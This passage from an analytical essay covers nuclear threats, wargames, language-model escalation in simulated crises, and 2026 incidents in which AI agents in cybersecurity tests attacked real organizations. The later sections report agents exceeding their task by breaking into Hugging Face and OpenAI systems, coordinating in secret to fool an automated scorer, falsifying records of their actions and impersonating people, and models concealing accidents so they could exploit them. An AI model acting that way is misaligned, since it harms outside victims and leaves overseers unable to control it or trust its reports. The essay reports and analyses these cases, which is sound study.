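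Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop Again* reports three survey experiments in Britain that use the same hypothetical crisis. In 2030 Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, and NATO must decide whether to attack the invaders with missiles and strike aircraft. Putin has vaguely warned NATO not to attack and said that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack.

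All respondents first answered questions about that version, then read another in which Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of a NATO attack. In the first experiment, half the respondents read that Putin himself would make the final decision. The other half read that a computer would make it, with an AI system launching automatically if Russian sensors detected the attack. In both cases, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

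That first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO went ahead, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for going ahead fell from 54 to 45 per cent. But the explicit threats made people see Russia as more dangerous, want much higher defence spending and be less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons.

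Automation strengthened some of these effects. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would. Twenty per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when a computer would decide, compared with 11 per cent when he would. Automation made no significant difference to how threatening Russia seemed, or to views on military spending and disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the explicit threat had already left little room for those answers to shift further.

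A repeat of the experiment in February 2024, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentences about who would have the final say, because a real system might have an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. They were also a little less willing to cross the line, but that difference was no longer statistically significant, so the blunt wording may have partly caused the earlier one.

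In October 2024 they put the second wording to 117 members of the British Parliament. Each MP read both explicit threats, in random order.

| Average answer from MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, ordinary launch | Nuclear threat, automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
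| Chance of a mistaken nuclear launch if NATO does not cross it | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more credible than the ordinary one, but they were more inclined to give way to it. Support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower when the launch was automated. On the full scale the difference was only 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04 in a one-sided test for an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, which is weak evidence.

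Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and may have preferred the safer course. Or they may have thought that backing away from an unprecedented machine would be easier to explain to voters. The second explanation resembles Johnson's argument that leaders find it less humiliating to step back from a danger outside their control.

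### The danger that remains after giving way

The last row of the table matters most for the drones in the strait, because their owner needs the navy to expect to be safer if it leaves. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use after defiance by about 12 points, and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch without defiance by more than 13. On average, then, people thought automation made defying and complying more dangerous by about the same amount.

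By the MPs' estimates, giving way would reduce the risk only a little under either threat. They put the risk at 39.1 per cent if NATO crossed an automated line and 28.2 per cent if it didn't, so about 72 per cent of the risk would remain if NATO complied. Under the ordinary threat, about 68 per cent would remain. In the earlier example with equal stakes, once slightly more than half of the risk remained after compliance, no level of risk could both make the rival give way and benefit the owner.

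Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may help the side making the threat by encouraging the other side to back down. This works if backing down would end the danger, as it would if Putin switched the system off once NATO gave way. Respondents had no promise that he would. The public still became more opposed to crossing the line in the first experiment, so many people may avoid a frightening situation without comparing the risk of crossing the line with the risk of backing down.

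The percentages are also too high to take literally. A British government that believed there was a 26 per cent chance of a mistaken Russian launch would be unlikely to be debating air strikes in Estonia. People often give large numbers when they mean "possible." The comparison between versions is more reliable than the percentages themselves, but it doesn't show whether a real government would distinguish a 2 per cent risk from a 4 per cent one. The usable range of risk in the island example was no wider than that gap.

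### A certain response and a chance of one

Putin's automated threat is a commitment threat, since the machine is programmed to retaliate, whereas the drones in the strait may never fire. Evidence that people fear such a threat doesn't show that they would fear a machine that might misbehave.

The MPs gave the automated response only a 39 per cent chance. But they were presumably doubting Putin, his engineers, or the whole idea that Russia would start a nuclear war over Estonia, rather than wondering what a working system would do next. In the scenario, Putin had also drawn a clear line, and trustworthy intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. The drones' owner would struggle to provide either a clear line or that kind of confirmation.

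To test the threat that leaves something to chance, an experiment could place respondents on the blockading side and vary five things:

- what might attack their ships: a commander, software that always fires when a ship crosses a line, or software that may fire although nobody ordered it
- the chance of such an attack over a fortnight, perhaps 1, 5 or 20 per cent
- whether the danger ends when the ships leave or mostly remains
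- whether the cause is a faulty sensor or a goal that the software has learned
- whether respondents have only the owner's word for any of this, or their own side's intelligence too.

Respondents would then choose between staying, leaving and destroying the drones. Schwartz and Horowitz did not offer the option of attacking the launch system, though people might well have wanted it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer published in 2023, in which many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

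Such an experiment would need nearly 400 respondents in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support for leaving from 50 to 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To detect a rise to only 55 per cent, it would need about 1,560 in each group. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public, but not that many MPs, because the House of Commons has only 650 members.

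Researchers have already used parts of this design. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomized trial with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the organizers varied how much players knew about how extensively a rival great power had built AI into its national security system. This is close to the last item on the list, but not the same, because a state can use a great deal of AI and control it well.

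Other wargames have included a weapon that malfunctions. A players' brief from the Hoover Institution (2023), a research centre at Stanford, describes a crisis over Taiwan in which China holds an exercise that looks like a rehearsal for invasion and the United States sends a carrier group. In one wargame with a similar setting, American players have a new autonomous weapon, and learn partway through that the president set it to fire automatically and that a misfire caused Chinese casualties. The designers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's response, but every version included the misfire, so it could not be compared with an ordered attack. The players were also on the side that owned the weapon, whereas Schelling's threat depends on how the other side reacts.

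General surveys about autonomous weapons help even less here. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked people in nine countries whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control, and whether lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. The questions were meant to capture only opposition on principle, not opposition that depends on consequences such as the risk of escalation. A voter who opposes the drones on principle may want a treaty banning them and still not want the navy to withdraw.

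### RAND's game at machine speed

RAND, an American research institute, used a wargame to study forces that act too quickly for their commanders to keep up. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong, the project's lead author, describes a scenario in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. Her team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause a crisis to escalate just as fast.

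*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Wong and her colleagues, found that the speed of autonomous systems in a wargame led to escalation that the players had not intended. It was a single exploratory game without a slower version for comparison. It shows that experienced people can escalate unintentionally in this way, but not how often they would, or whether they would have avoided it with more time.

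Players also chose different autonomy settings for their systems to signal resolve and commitment. This is the best evidence so far that people given such settings will think of using them as the drones' owner does in the strait. It is weaker evidence that an opponent outside a game would understand the signal, because players look for meaning in each other's moves.

The RAND team concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If the navy answers the owner's pressure by turning two of its five ships around, an officer watching from the island would probably see the start of a withdrawal, but software trained to track threats might register two ships at a new angle and three still closing in. Raising autonomy therefore sends a signal to the navy's commanders but leaves the owner's own forces less able to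 recognize their reply. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, concludes more broadly that governments must now plan for humans deterring machines, machines deterring humans and machines deterring each other.

In RAND's wargame, crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones. The team also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment, which is more encouraging than Leys's worry about replacing American troops in Korea with robots. Both findings can hold if crewed ships deter better but allies judge a government's commitment by more than whether its ships have crews.

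### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the shootdown. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) opens with these two incidents and then tests whether the drone's lack of a crew explains Russia's different responses.

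He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis. They played American military planners helping an invented ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. In the scenario, Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. For four teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was a crewed MC-12, whose four crew members died.

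All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft was lost, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed version only once in 35 times. Seven teams is a very small sample, but their conversations are consistent with this result. In a crewed game, an Army colonel said "The gloves are off." The drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill and agreed that they would not go to war over a Predator.

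Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths don't explain the whole difference.

The first implication for the strait is that the owner may do little if the navy destroys its drones. That weakens the threat, because if the navy's government expects restraint, destroying the drones looks safer and so more attractive than leaving. Lin-Greenberg reports that in another of his wargames, players were more likely to shoot down drones because they expected no retaliation.

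If the drones kill sailors, the navy's government is in the same position as the teams that lost a crew, and the restraint people show over a lost drone does not protect the drones' owner. Clashes between drones may stay small, but sinking even one destroyer might lead to air strikes. The risk of war would then depend less on how often the software fires than on whether it fires at people. However, the players believed that Katunia had chosen to shoot. If they had been told that its air-defence software fired without an order, some might have held back, and others might have been angrier that Katunia had relied on such software. It would be easy to test this with Lin-Greenberg's scenario.

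Recent incidents fit Lin-Greenberg's findings. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down (Dizikes, 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*). Lin-Greenberg, whose later book Dizikes describes, warns of a moral hazard, because leaders who think losing drones matters little may send them into more confrontations. He told Dizikes that it is still an open question what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

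### Players and presidents

These studies are most informative when they compare two versions of one story. If people who differ only in which version they read give different answers, the wording caused the difference. Historical cases can't show cause and effect so clearly. According to War on the Rocks, wargames are valuable partly because they show how and why players reach their decisions, and players bring habits and beliefs that might never come up in an interview.

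Elites and the public seem to respond more similarly in experiments than one might expect, though they differ more on this subject. A 2022 review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, compared 162 effects in matched experiments on the two groups. Over 98 per cent pointed in the same direction, and almost 90 per cent did not differ in size. But other studies have found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and automation impressed the British MPs less than it did the public.

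Neither group faced real consequences for its choices. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and compressed time may make players take more risks than they would in a real crisis. A respondent can support air strikes in a questionnaire without the distress of ordering real ones, and an MP who reads two paragraphs about an AI launch system doesn't hear generals disagree about whether it works. The experiments also begin after the threat has arrived and with clear intelligence, whereas leaders in a real crisis in the strait would spend much of it arguing about what had happened.

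People who give advice may also choose differently from the person who has to decide. Lin-Greenberg's players were planners recommending a response to a senior commander, and every team that lost a crew wanted to strike. In 1962 Kennedy's advisers had agreed on a strike if a U-2 was shot down, but when one was, Kennedy put the strike off.

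## How AI models behave in simulated crises

Researchers run some wargames without human players, using large language models, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, to play governments. Each model reads a description of a crisis, picks an action from a list that may range from a peace offer to a nuclear strike, and explains its choice. Another program works out the consequences, and the next turn begins.

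### Escalation without a provocation

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early simulation in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight invented countries, all played by copies of one model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and ran ten games with each from three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and no incident. They did not tell the models that the events were simulated.

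The researchers scored actions by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 4 for posturing, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, even when nothing had happened, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. In some games the score rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps. Nuclear strikes made up 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. They made up about 7 per cent of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once gave the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

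The average score is a poor guide to the danger because a government facing Schelling's kind of threat would care mostly about rare nuclear strikes, which may hardly move the average. In the games that began without an incident, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama 2 only 4.4, although GPT-4 took no violent action and Llama 2 sometimes used nuclear weapons. Llama 2 took about a third as many actions, which kept its average low, and its nuclear strikes were too rare to raise it much.

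In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued that the alarm was premature. They repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B, and cut its average score by 48 per cent by lowering its temperature, which controls how random the output is. A short instruction to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57 per cent, and the nuclear strikes stopped. But they ran only ten games with each change, and a model that used nuclear weapons in one game out of five would have about a one-in-nine chance of playing ten games without using them.

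If fewer than 50 extra words can halve a model's escalation, other words can presumably raise it. That would give the drones' owner one more setting that the navy can't see. The danger would also be less credible, because a navy that knew how easily the owner could reduce escalation would doubt that it was beyond the owner's control.

### Models and experts in the same wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used the Taiwan wargame in which an American autonomous weapon misfires and kills Chinese crews. It compared 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models that each simulated a whole team. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

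All three models were more likely than the experts to tell crews to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Some versions of the briefing said the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. With this list, GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels and to use the weapon fully automatically. The drones' owner could likewise make its software more likely to fire by ordering it to protect the fleet first and avoid a war third.

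The simulated team discussions were bland and agreeable. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. If a commander had asked one of these models to simulate a dissenting officer, the result would probably have been less useful than Arkhipov was.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In February 2026 Payne, who had earlier imagined the Universal Schelling Machine, published the results of a tournament between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair met six times, and each model played itself once. The models led two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more warheads and the other with more troops.

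On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, an attack on the rival's capital and population centres. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough territorial lead ended the game.

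By Payne's count, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The true share may be a little lower, because he counted every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those are only threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model (Gemini) chose it only once. Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly.

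The rival de-escalated on the next turn after only a quarter of the 268 moves at the level of nuclear signalling or above. It is hard to tell from this how well the threats worked without knowing how often models de-escalated after an ordinary turn.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than anything else. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight when the game had a deadline. Its typical peak escalation rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to threatening the rival's cities. In one game, a mining concession would go to whichever side held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and launched a limited nuclear strike, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It won the game.

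Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they appeared in. In one scenario, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat meant the end of the model's regime. But GPT-5.2 also crossed the nuclear threshold in the deadline games about minerals and a Berlin-style standoff, where national survival was not directly at stake, so the deadline probably contributed. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it reluctant to escalate. An order to reopen a strait by Friday could then have changed its behavior, even though the software was the same.

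### Accidents in the tournament

Payne also built accidents into the rules. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, the game had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, of replacing that choice with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the model whose move had changed was told that the change was an accident. The 46 accidents affected 18 of the 21 games.

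Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars were accidents. It chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, but the simulation's accident rule turned both choices into attacks on Gemini's cities. Gemini, which had predicted a milder move each time, lost both games immediately. *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (Peiris, 2026) mentions these two wars but not that they were accidental.

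The prompts invited the models to consider telling their rivals about an accident, but none told them. Several wrote privately about exploiting an accident. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident had opened a "'madman' window," because the rival might now think it would escalate unpredictably. Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure territory it had gained. In one game, Claude worried that its accident might instead have revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

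The models generally mistook their rivals' accidents for deliberate aggression, the same mistake Johnson expects human leaders to make about machines. But assuming intent was often reasonable. On the middle and upper rungs of the escalation ladder, Claude went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its moves, while the chance of an accident was never above 15 per cent. If Claude had said a strike was unintended, its rival would have had little reason to believe it.

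The accidents in the game did not work as a threat that leaves something to chance, because the rival never learned that chance was involved and saw only a bolder opponent. A version in which both sides knew the odds of an accident on every rung of the escalation ladder would test Schelling's idea more directly, because a model might then stay on a lower rung to avoid the risk.

### Single decisions and whole crises

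*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict Payne. It reports about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and later versions of Claude and Gemini. In questions about crises, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

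Part of the difference comes from whether strikes are counted by decision or by game. An average game in the tournament had about 16 turns and two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision carried a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include one. Payne's models reached the level of a limited strike or higher in at least 4 per cent of their moves, so the gap per decision is much smaller than the gap between 2 and 95 per cent suggests. The rest may come from the deadlines, the provocations of a live opponent, and rules that reward the bolder side. The chance of a strike over a whole crisis matters more to a government than the chance per decision.

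Jensen and colleagues asked the models every question five times, in shuffled order. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Answers also varied with the country being advised. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States, though the researchers note that some of these differences may reflect real differences in strategy.

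If an owner couldn't predict which of the five answers its software would give, the owner would have something close to Schelling's roulette wheel. But the researchers ran the models at a fairly high temperature. An owner could remove some of the randomness by lowering it, and a rival may ask why the owner hasn't.

### When the other side gives way

Software that behaved like the models in these simulations could create two problems for its owner in the strait. It might escalate without provocation, as in the games that Rivera and colleagues started without an incident, in which case the danger would not depend on what the navy did. Or it might practise brinkmanship itself, and the danger might then depend on the navy's conduct in the wrong way.

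A rival has little reason to give way if doing so doesn't make it safer, and in the tournament restraint tended to invite more pressure. Rivals learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back in open-ended games and escalated as a result. In a game about fear of a first strike, Claude opened cautiously, Gemini de-escalated in response, and Claude then gradually raised the pressure until it won. Planning software that behaved this way would increase the pressure when a navy withdrew, so most of the risk might remain after the navy complied.

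The owner would also lose control of the bargaining. The owner may have wanted a random danger that it could describe honestly to the other side, but a model that hides accidents because they make it look fearsome is using the danger in its own strategy. In 1962 Khrushchev could write to Kennedy about the stray U-2, but a model relied on to draft such a message might advise a leader to say nothing.

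Peiris worries more about sequences of actions than about any single one. She argues that safety training makes a model judge whether each action is acceptable, but nothing checks where a series of acceptable actions is heading. Her argument fits Schelling's picture of a slope that steepens, and the gap she describes is a real weakness in software that works for hours without supervision. The argument describes the tournament less well, because a nuclear strike on an army does not look safe even on its own.

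### From a chat model to a weapon

Small changes in the setup of these games can greatly change the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? (2026)* reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but that all nine models tested will play when the same decision is a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Few governments would think to test whether the language a staff officer types in affects the risk of war.

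The models also have nothing to lose. In the tournament, a game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a model that unilaterally destroyed its rival's cities could win. Escalating was often a good strategy, and refusing to concede may have been too. Schelling's argument depends on both sides fearing disaster, but these rules let one side gain from it.

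The models may also have been imitating their training text, which probably includes Schelling's books and many accounts of Nixon. The briefing for one of the two leaders also called him unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so when Gemini wrote that unpredictability was its tool, it was partly repeating its instructions. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same briefing, whichever leader they played. This shows that the briefing was not decisive, but the models could still have been imitating different parts of the same literature. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that models escalate because scholars have written more about how wars grow than about how they stop.

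A reckless weapon is no safer for having learned its recklessness by copying a strategist. Imitation matters more when simulations are used to test theory, because if a model trained on Schelling behaves as he described, that is weak evidence that he was right about people. The models' explanations need similar caution, because a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. Payne made the models write their assessments before choosing, which helps, though he accepts that it doesn't settle whether the stated reasons drove the choices.

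The drones in the strait would need software that recognizes ships, steers and judges when a drone is under attack. They would probably not run on a chat model playing a president, so results from a text game are weak evidence of how often they would fire by mistake. Language models are more likely to affect a crisis as advisers. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at the American command in Europe who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. A person would still decide, but the officer might ask only once and pass on a nuclear threat that the model would not have suggested if asked again.

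A closer test would connect a model to simulated drones, give it a mission and rules for opening fire, cut its radio link partway through, and have the opposing ships withdraw to see whether the model stopped. Even that would leave the real risk uncertain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* warns that nobody can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. An owner would face that problem whether trying to reassure the navy or frighten it.

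## AI systems that have acted outside their orders

In 2026, AI systems attacked real organizations that nobody had told them to attack. The best-documented cases involve civilian language models that developers or evaluators were testing as agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out long tasks by themselves. The evidence on weapons is older, more limited and mostly secret.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

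In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software by launching tens of thousands of agents and telling each to break into a practice target and bring back a hidden piece of data. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to see the most the models could do. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

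METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found that agents stuck on impossible tasks had worked out how to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using this message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in.

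The agents could already produce the hidden data by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things."

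Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that held back for this reason until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Agents running the same software can therefore disagree, as the officers on B-59 did, but in this case the refusals did not stop the attack.

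The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected login details for other systems. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, but the software had attacked its owner as well as an outsider, a danger Altmann and Sauer raised about autonomous weapons.

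### Tests at Anthropic and in Britain

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organizations during similar exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises.

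The model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. A third model, which Anthropic had not released, broke into an unrelated company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It also withdrew its original view, from July, that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures in how the models behaved. After re-running parts of the attacks, it decided that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercises.

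The August *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of which came from Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and stressed that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone.

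These tests give very different rates. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search came from six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI's figure is about 1 in 12. The samples differ, since AISI's agents all had open internet access and many of Anthropic's runs probably did not. The odds depend heavily on details of the set-up, which makes them hard to state to a rival.

In October, agents being tested by another company probed the website of Epoch AI, a research institute, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that they reached no private data. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a post on the Russian technology blog andreyex.ru, says the testers had given the agents a deliberately impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop, but had not told them to hack anything. When the testers substituted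 a copy of the site, some agents recognized it as a copy and got back to the real one.

Nobody has a reliable total of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote that developers and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, a count that doesn't show how serious each one was. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. No court has ruled on that claim. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says all the large developers face such risks.

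### What the operators knew and did

OpenAI did not choose to attack Hugging Face, and it connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. One OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

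Anthropic took longer to learn of its incidents. The earliest happened in January and came to light in August, and the first two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In the strait, the navy would notice a sunk ship at once, perhaps before the drones' owner knew that its own drones were responsible.

The developers then tried to regain control. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and kept many jobs involving its newer Astra models on hold until they met stricter security rules. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar response, in which the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several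 weeks.

This resembles how Kennedy and Khrushchev behaved in the last days of the missile crisis, but it is weak evidence about states. A software company loses customers if people think its products are out of control, whereas a government in a crisis might gain an island by seeming to have lost control of its weapons. The incidents show that an owner can persuade outsiders that it has lost control. OpenAI's account was easy to believe because admitting the attack was embarrassing, the victim had its own records, and METR's investigators read transcripts of what the agents did. A government that wanted to prove its drones were unreliable could offer similar evidence, but it would have to let foreigners read its weapons' logs.

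Even with that access, the investigation had serious limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model involved, and read more than a thousand very long transcripts using AI tools that it called often unreliable. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, mostly in small trials. An owner checking its drones' logs after a sinking might also be misled by falsified records and honestly report something false.

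The attacks would also have made poor threats because they did not depend on what the victims did. Hugging Face had taken no action against OpenAI's agents, and no concession would have stopped them. It could only shut them out, as it did on 13 July.

YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an internal Australian government server and wrote files to it. Australia, an American ally that was not in a crisis with the United States, responded by opening a forensic investigation. China might have been less patient if it had found an American agent on one of its servers during a blockade.

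### Patriot missiles in 2003

The clearest military failures are more than twenty years old. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the jet turned.

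A day later, another Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought he was about to come under fire and launched a missile that hit the radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), officers had ordered the launchers made ready against what looked like a ballistic missile, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired.

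The F-16 incident is the most relevant to Schelling because a machine's mistake led a person to shoot first in self-defence. Both were on the same side and had shared radio networks and commanders who could sort it out, which a navy and a hostile drone fleet would not have.

A Defense Science Board task force later explained why such failures were hard to avoid. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over some 60 Patriot units, giving the units perhaps millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even at a failure rate of about one in a million or less, they shot down two aircraft, killing three people.

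### Drones in the field

Armed forces have lost control of armed drones, though the known cases mostly involve lost communication links rather than bad decisions by software. In 2009 an American crew lost contact with an armed Reaper over Afghanistan, and an American fighter shot it down before it could leave the country. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70 combat drones over eastern Ukraine, apparently because its operators could no longer control it. Both air forces destroyed an expensive aircraft rather than let it fly on uncontrolled, which again suggests that owners see lost control as a problem to end.

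Evidence about software choosing targets is much poorer. Both armies in Ukraine use drones that can steer the last stretch of an attack after jamming cuts the radio link, usually towards a target that a person has picked. If one hits the wrong truck, an observer can't tell whether the pilot, the jamming or the software was at fault. Armies post videos of their hits but seldom explain their misses. Few cases of an autonomous drone picking the wrong target in combat have been publicly confirmed, but outsiders can't tell from this whether the drones' error rate is high or low.

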